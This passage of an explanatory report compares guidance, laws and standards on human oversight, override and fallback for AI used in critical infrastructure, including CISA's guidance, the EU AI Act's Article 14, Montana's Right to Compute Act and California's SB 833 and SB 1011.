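| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state |
| 2 | Control-room systems for one process | Models spot early signs of trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Systems for the whole site | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents improve office work and analyse data from the plant |

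At level 1, a model can act on equipment directly. At levels 2 and 3, its output mostly informs an operator, who decides what to do. Language models and agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, usually run on the office network and use copies of plant data. The table includes both established and potential uses and names no plants, so it does not show how common any use is.

*SB 1011* (2026), an analysis for California lawmakers by the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, describes a generative AI system at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The system searches the plant's files and a database from the federal nuclear regulator, and assembles information for regulatory filings. The committee calls it the first commercial use of generative AI at an American nuclear plant. The system handles paperwork and does not control equipment, so a mistake would put a false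 statement in a document.

Other automation in California has much more authority over equipment. An automatic recloser cuts the power when it detects a fault on a line, and restores it if the fault was temporary. Automatic shut-off valves stop the flow of gas when the pressure in a pipe changes or an earthquake sensor trips. These devices can follow fixed rules and do not need machine learning. Giving the simplest automation the most authority makes sense, because engineers can check a fixed rule far more thoroughly than a language model.

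Robots are an intermediate case. Sharma and Pursiainen describe drones that inspect transmission towers and underwater vehicles that survey subsea equipment. AI may steer these machines, but they mostly observe the infrastructure and do not operate it, for example by opening a breaker. A drone that loses its way can still hit a power line.

An operator may also acquire AI without making a major decision to install it, for example when a waterworks replaces an old controller with a new one that includes it. CISA notes that some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. It expects more devices whose AI can help modify how equipment is controlled.

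### Why advice is the easier job

When AI gives advice, people often have plenty of time to check it. CISA gives a fictional example of a company that wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. If the prediction is wrong, the company may replace a part too early. An engineer has weeks to inspect the generator before anything irreversible happens, which is more than enough time.

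Wrong advice can still cause harm by wearing out people's attention. CISA tells companies to compare a model's false alarms with how often real faults occur, because a model that seems accurate can be wrong most of the times it sounds an alarm. Suppose that a company has 1,000 pumps and 10 of them will fail next month. The model detects 9 of the 10, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the healthy ones:

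**share of alarms that are real = real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms)**

There are 9 real alarms and about 50 false ones (5 per cent of 990), so 15 per cent of the alarms are real. An operator who keeps finding healthy pumps will probably start to ignore the alarms. If the company reduced the false alarm rate to 0.5 per cent, there would be about 5 false alarms, and nearly two-thirds of all alarms would be real.

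### The December 2025 guidance

CISA advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. It urges caution with any AI that directly influences control, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. Where AI changes a controller's instructions, CISA says companies should add points at which a person intervenes. A safety threshold or a reading from a separate sensor could trigger the intervention.

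The agencies are stricter about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". These models can produce plausible but false information. Their developers also usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. An engineer who gets a correct answer in a test therefore can't assume the model will give it again during an emergency.

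For any process that uses AI, the guidance recommends a failsafe that returns control to traditional automation or to people. The company should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be to trigger this. Traditional automation is the better fallback for a fast process. For example, a waterworks might let AI choose pump speeds to save electricity. If the AI fails, an ordinary level controller can take over at once, without anyone adjusting the pumps by hand. This is close to runtime assurance, with the ordinary controller as the simple, trusted one.

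Companies should also plan how to bypass or replace the AI and include those steps in their emergency procedures. CISA suggests negotiating this before buying. The contract can set conditions for switching AI features on and off, with the operator in control, and the buyer can ask whether the product works without the supplier's cloud service. If the AI runs on the supplier's computers, a plant that cuts its outside connections to stop an intruder also loses the AI.

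Many uses of AI do not require the ability to send commands. CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no standing access to the plant's network. A maintenance model that only receives readings cannot open a valve, even if it gives bad advice. This limit is firmer than instructing the model not to open valves, because it does not depend on the model's behaviour.

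The agencies share Bainbridge's concern that people who rely on automation lose the ability to work without it. They recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or their own senses. For example, an operator who is told that a bearing is failing can go and listen to it. These checks expose bad predictions and keep staff familiar with the equipment. But they don't give staff practice in running the plant by hand, and the guidance sets no schedule for that practice.

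All of this is voluntary. CISA also acknowledges that most international technical standards for AI suit office computing better than industrial equipment. It says it is unclear whether current methods of explaining an AI system's decisions are good enough for operational technology. An operator may therefore have to override a recommendation without knowing why the AI made it.

### The stop function in European law

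The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for AI that it classes as high-risk. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, the high-risk class includes safety components used to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity.

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can oversee these systems, and lists what they must be able to do:

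1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure.

The supplier must build these abilities into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both. The list applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so a supplier could argue that some items do not suit a particular product.

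Article 14 requires the stop procedure to let the system "come to a halt in a safe state". This is simple for a lathe but harder for an AI system that controls pumps. If the AI stops and the pumps keep running at their last speed, a tank may overflow. If the pumps stop too, a town may lose water pressure. To reach a safe state, the supplier and the waterworks have to decide what will control the pumps after the AI stops. Article 14 does not mention a fallback, although a sensible reading of "safe state" would often require one.

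The power to reverse an output is more useful in lending and recruitment, which the high-risk category also includes, than in infrastructure. A bank can reconsider a rejected loan, but outputs in infrastructure can have physical effects that no one can undo, such as the escape of gas.

Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Normally, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though there are exceptions for police and border work. A similar rule for fast grid control would be a mistake, because a fault would continue while the two people checked.

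According to the introduction to the act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, suppliers should where appropriate build in operating limits that the AI cannot override, and the people who oversee it should have the necessary competence, training and authority. Such a limit could keep an AI system from setting a pump above a certain speed even if the operator is not watching. Introductory passages in EU law help courts interpret the binding articles but do not normally create duties themselves.

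### Later dates and exemptions

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main reason was that the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready. According to the law firm Cooley, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those in critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI that forms a safety component of a regulated product.

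If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This could matter more for industrial controllers than for office software, since a plant may keep a controller for decades. It also gives suppliers a reason not to redesign an old product, even when a redesign would make it safer.

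The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component. AI that only assists users or improves performance will not automatically count as high-risk if its failure poses no risk to health or safety. Much of the predictive maintenance that CISA describes may therefore fall outside the rules. This is reasonable for a model used to schedule the repainting of a tank, but less so for one used to advise operators on whether a relief valve needs replacing. The supplier has to consider what happens if people act on incorrect advice from the model.

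Autonomous machinery, such as a driverless forklift, now comes mainly under the EU's Machinery Regulation. Under the original AI Act, its makers could have had to satisfy both laws. Cooley explains that most of the Act's high-risk provisions no longer apply directly to machinery. Article 14 is presumably among them. Instead, the Commission has to add relevant health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation. One set of rules should be easier for manufacturers to follow, but how well people can override an AI-controlled machine will depend partly on what the Commission adds.

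### An international specification on controllability

Laws often leave technical detail to standards. ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024 is an international specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. Sharma and Pursiainen report that it emphasises the ability to observe the system, transfer control, handle uncertainty and verify that the system is controllable. They conclude that infrastructure operators should accept more AI autonomy only if they can monitor the system, interrupt it and take over in time.

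Transferring control requires a person or another system to take over when the AI stops. In the pump example, pressing stop ends the AI's control, but the transfer is complete only when the level controller or an operator is regulating the water again. Testing the whole transfer reveals problems that testing only the button would miss, such as an operator having to log in to another computer before taking over.

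A related document, ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, covers the use of safety functions without AI to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. For example, when AI sets the pressure in a vessel, a mechanical relief valve protects the vessel even if the transfer of control takes too long.

### What Montana removed

Montana enacted a Right to Compute Act in April 2025. Its main purpose is to limit government restrictions on owning and using computers, but it also has a clause on critical infrastructure. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) shows how lawmakers rewrote that clause:

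| Subject | Original bill | After amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the AI's control | The company must be able to disable it and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time" | Removed |
| Effects of a shutdown | The company must consider disruption to the infrastructure | Removed |
| Running without AI | The company must have a fallback, review its plan every year and test it | Removed |
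| Risk management policy | Must include the fallback | Must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework |

Montana's law as enacted, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025), does not require a company to write its policy until it has deployed the AI. A plan prepared under federal requirements also meets this requirement. One of the frameworks the law recommends is "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI.

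A company could still put an override in its policy, but the law does not require one. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes the change as softening a shutdown requirement into a policy requirement. The State Policy Network, which supports right-to-compute laws, still presents the clause as a targeted safeguard for uses with serious consequences. That description fits the original clause better, because a written policy does not give an operator a way to disconnect the AI.

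The amendment may also make a future shutdown rule harder to defend. Under the act, a restriction on computing that infringes people's rights must serve a compelling public interest. The original bill's examples of such interests included the ability to shut down AI and return a facility to human control. Lawmakers replaced this example with the ability to require a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a Montana city could still argue for a shutdown rule, but it can no longer cite that example.

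### California's two bills

California's SB 833 began in 2025 as a statement that the legislature intended to ban AI from making or carrying out plans for critical infrastructure. Senator Jerry McNerney then turned it into a bill on human oversight. The California Assembly quotes his view that AI must remain "a tool controlled by humans". The Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 3 June 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833*.

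GovBuddy's text of *SB 833* applies only to state agencies that run or oversee critical infrastructure. A person would have to monitor the AI in real time and approve every plan or action before the AI carried it out. If the agency's oversight staff decided that this would be "substantially disruptive", the agency could review the AI's actions periodically instead.

The exception makes the bill workable for fast processes but removes most of its protection there. Waiting for approval is most disruptive where the AI acts fastest, so an agency would often be entitled to drop the approval requirement. A periodic review can find a pattern of bad decisions but cannot stop the first one. The bill does not require another safeguard, such as an independent shutdown system, to replace the approval.

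An Assembly committee held the bill back on 13 August 2026, after the bill's 1 July deadline for agencies to comply had passed. CalMatters' *SB 833* lists no later action.

McNerney had meanwhile introduced SB 1011, which covers electricity and gas utilities. *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) called it a second try. SB 1011's first version required human approval for every output of a "high-risk automated decision system", whether or not the system used AI. The Senate energy committee warned that this could stop utilities from using automatic reclosers and gas shut-off valves. That version also required utilities to test each system for 18 months with people approving all changes, but did not say whether this applied to equipment already in service.

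The California Municipal Utilities Association called the proposal a "de-facto ban". Its point about reclosers was strong, because a fallen line can start a fire while the device waits for permission to cut the power. McNerney argued for the bill on the grounds that AI makes mistakes and, without human oversight, could cause equipment failures and outages. Both arguments are sound, but they concern different equipment. The committee recommended limiting the bill to AI models, and McNerney amended it.

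The current version of the bill would require California's utilities commission to write standards by January 2028. McNerney had the bill moved to the Senate's inactive file on 28 May 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1011*.

### The texts against the five conditions

The rules cover the five conditions for a working override unevenly:

| Text | See the problem | Time | Authority | Physical means | Skill |
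|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 guidance | Yes | Warns about delays, but sets no limit | Partly, through defined roles | Yes, by returning to ordinary automation or manual control | Yes |
| Article 14 | Yes | No | Yes | A stop function | Understanding the AI, but not running the plant |
| Montana, original bill | No | "Reasonable" | Not stated | Yes, with a tested fallback | Only indirectly, through tests |
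| Montana, enacted law | No | No | No | No | No |
| SB 833 | Yes | No | Yes, through approval | No | Yearly training in AI safety |
| SB 1011, April 2026 draft | Yes | "Sufficient" | Yes, without penalty for refusing | No | Relevant expertise |

Most of the proposals give someone authority to refuse what the AI suggests. That authority is easy to write into law, but a working fallback costs money at every site. The only clear statements that companies should be able to keep the infrastructure running without AI are in the voluntary guidance and the clause that Montana deleted.

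Laws and guidance are least precise about time. A single time limit for all infrastructure would make little sense, since a reservoir may take days to run dry and a grid can collapse in seconds. But a law could require each company to state how long it has to act with its own equipment before harm becomes unavoidable, then show in a drill that its staff and equipment can respond sooner. If they cannot, the company would have to install automatic protection.

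### Human approval when events last seconds

The Spanish blackout shows what an approval rule would do in a fast emergency. Suppose that an AI system had detected the voltage rise at 12:32:00, taken 20 seconds to confirm it, and then needed a person's approval to connect shunt reactors:

| Time taken to approve | Reactors start connecting | Compared with the first large loss |
|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | 12:32:20 | 37 seconds before |
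| 30 seconds | 12:32:50 | 7 seconds before |
| 60 seconds | 12:33:20 | 23 seconds after |

An operator who took a minute to understand the request would have approved it after Spain and Portugal had begun to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. An operator might have approved it in time by taking only thirty seconds, but only if they were already watching and accepted the AI's reading without much checking. Changing the wording of SB 833 or Article 14 could not give the operator more time.

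People can instead approve the limits within which a system may act. Grid engineers could decide on a quiet day that the controller may connect up to a certain number of reactors if independent voltage readings agree. They would have time to test these limits against past events, unlike an operator with 30 seconds to decide. Operators could still block the controller and would review its actions afterwards. This fits the mode that Sharma and Pursiainen call "human in command", although they recommend it mainly for crises.

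The latest version of SB 1011 directs the commission to decide where in the deployment of an AI model human review should take place. The commission could therefore ask for a thorough review before a fast system goes into service and case-by-case approval for slower decisions, such as when to replace a transformer.

### Does required oversight become nominal?

Even when there is time, a person may approve whatever the AI proposes, which satisfies a rule requiring human approval but adds no protection. The April draft of SB 1011 addressed this more directly than the other texts. It would have required utilities to show that they employed enough reviewers to keep approval from becoming "nominal". It would also have required that reviewers have enough time and information, be free to refuse without being penalized, and have a workload that did not make refusal impractical.

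To illustrate the workload condition, suppose that an AI system proposes 400 actions in an eight-hour shift and that each takes three minutes to check properly. The checks would take 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours, so the company would need at least three reviewers. A single reviewer would have 72 seconds for each action and would have to approve many of them unread.

Lawmakers removed these detailed criteria in May. The California Legislature's *SB 1011*, an analysis of the amendments, argues that giving the commission more flexibility would reduce the state's costs while still supporting the bill's aims. The amended bill still requires enough staff for "meaningful" review, but would let the commission decide how many. Unions that represent utility workers co-sponsored the bill and have an interest in higher staffing, while the utilities that opposed it have an interest in lower costs. Regardless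 of these interests, to set a staffing level, the commission would need to know how many proposals there are and how long each check takes.

Article 14 deals with the problem mainly by keeping overseers aware of automation bias. Awareness may help, but it does not give a tired reviewer more time. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* cautions that oversight can be difficult and cannot deal with every risk, and that if an AI system causes harm, it will matter how closely the people involved followed the supplier's instructions. A reviewer with 72 seconds per decision could therefore be blamed for a mistake they had no realistic chance of catching.

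There are good arguments for requiring human oversight when decisions are few and slow. CISA argues that people add context the AI lacks, catch some of its errors and stay in practice for emergencies. For instance, an engineer may know that a pump's readings look odd because a contractor is working on it. Sharma and Pursiainen also think people are better at interpreting unfamiliar situations, though they accept that stress and too much information impair human judgement. These benefits depend on the reviewer considering each case, so requiring approval for every decision may produce less real oversight than requiring it only for the ten most serious decisions of the day.

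A company can test its reviewers by occasionally inserting recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many they reject. If they reject 18 out of 20, the approval step is probably worth keeping. If they reject only 4, the company needs more reviewers, fewer approvals or a different safeguard. The software would have to block any planted action that a reviewer approved, so the company should run the test on a simulator first.
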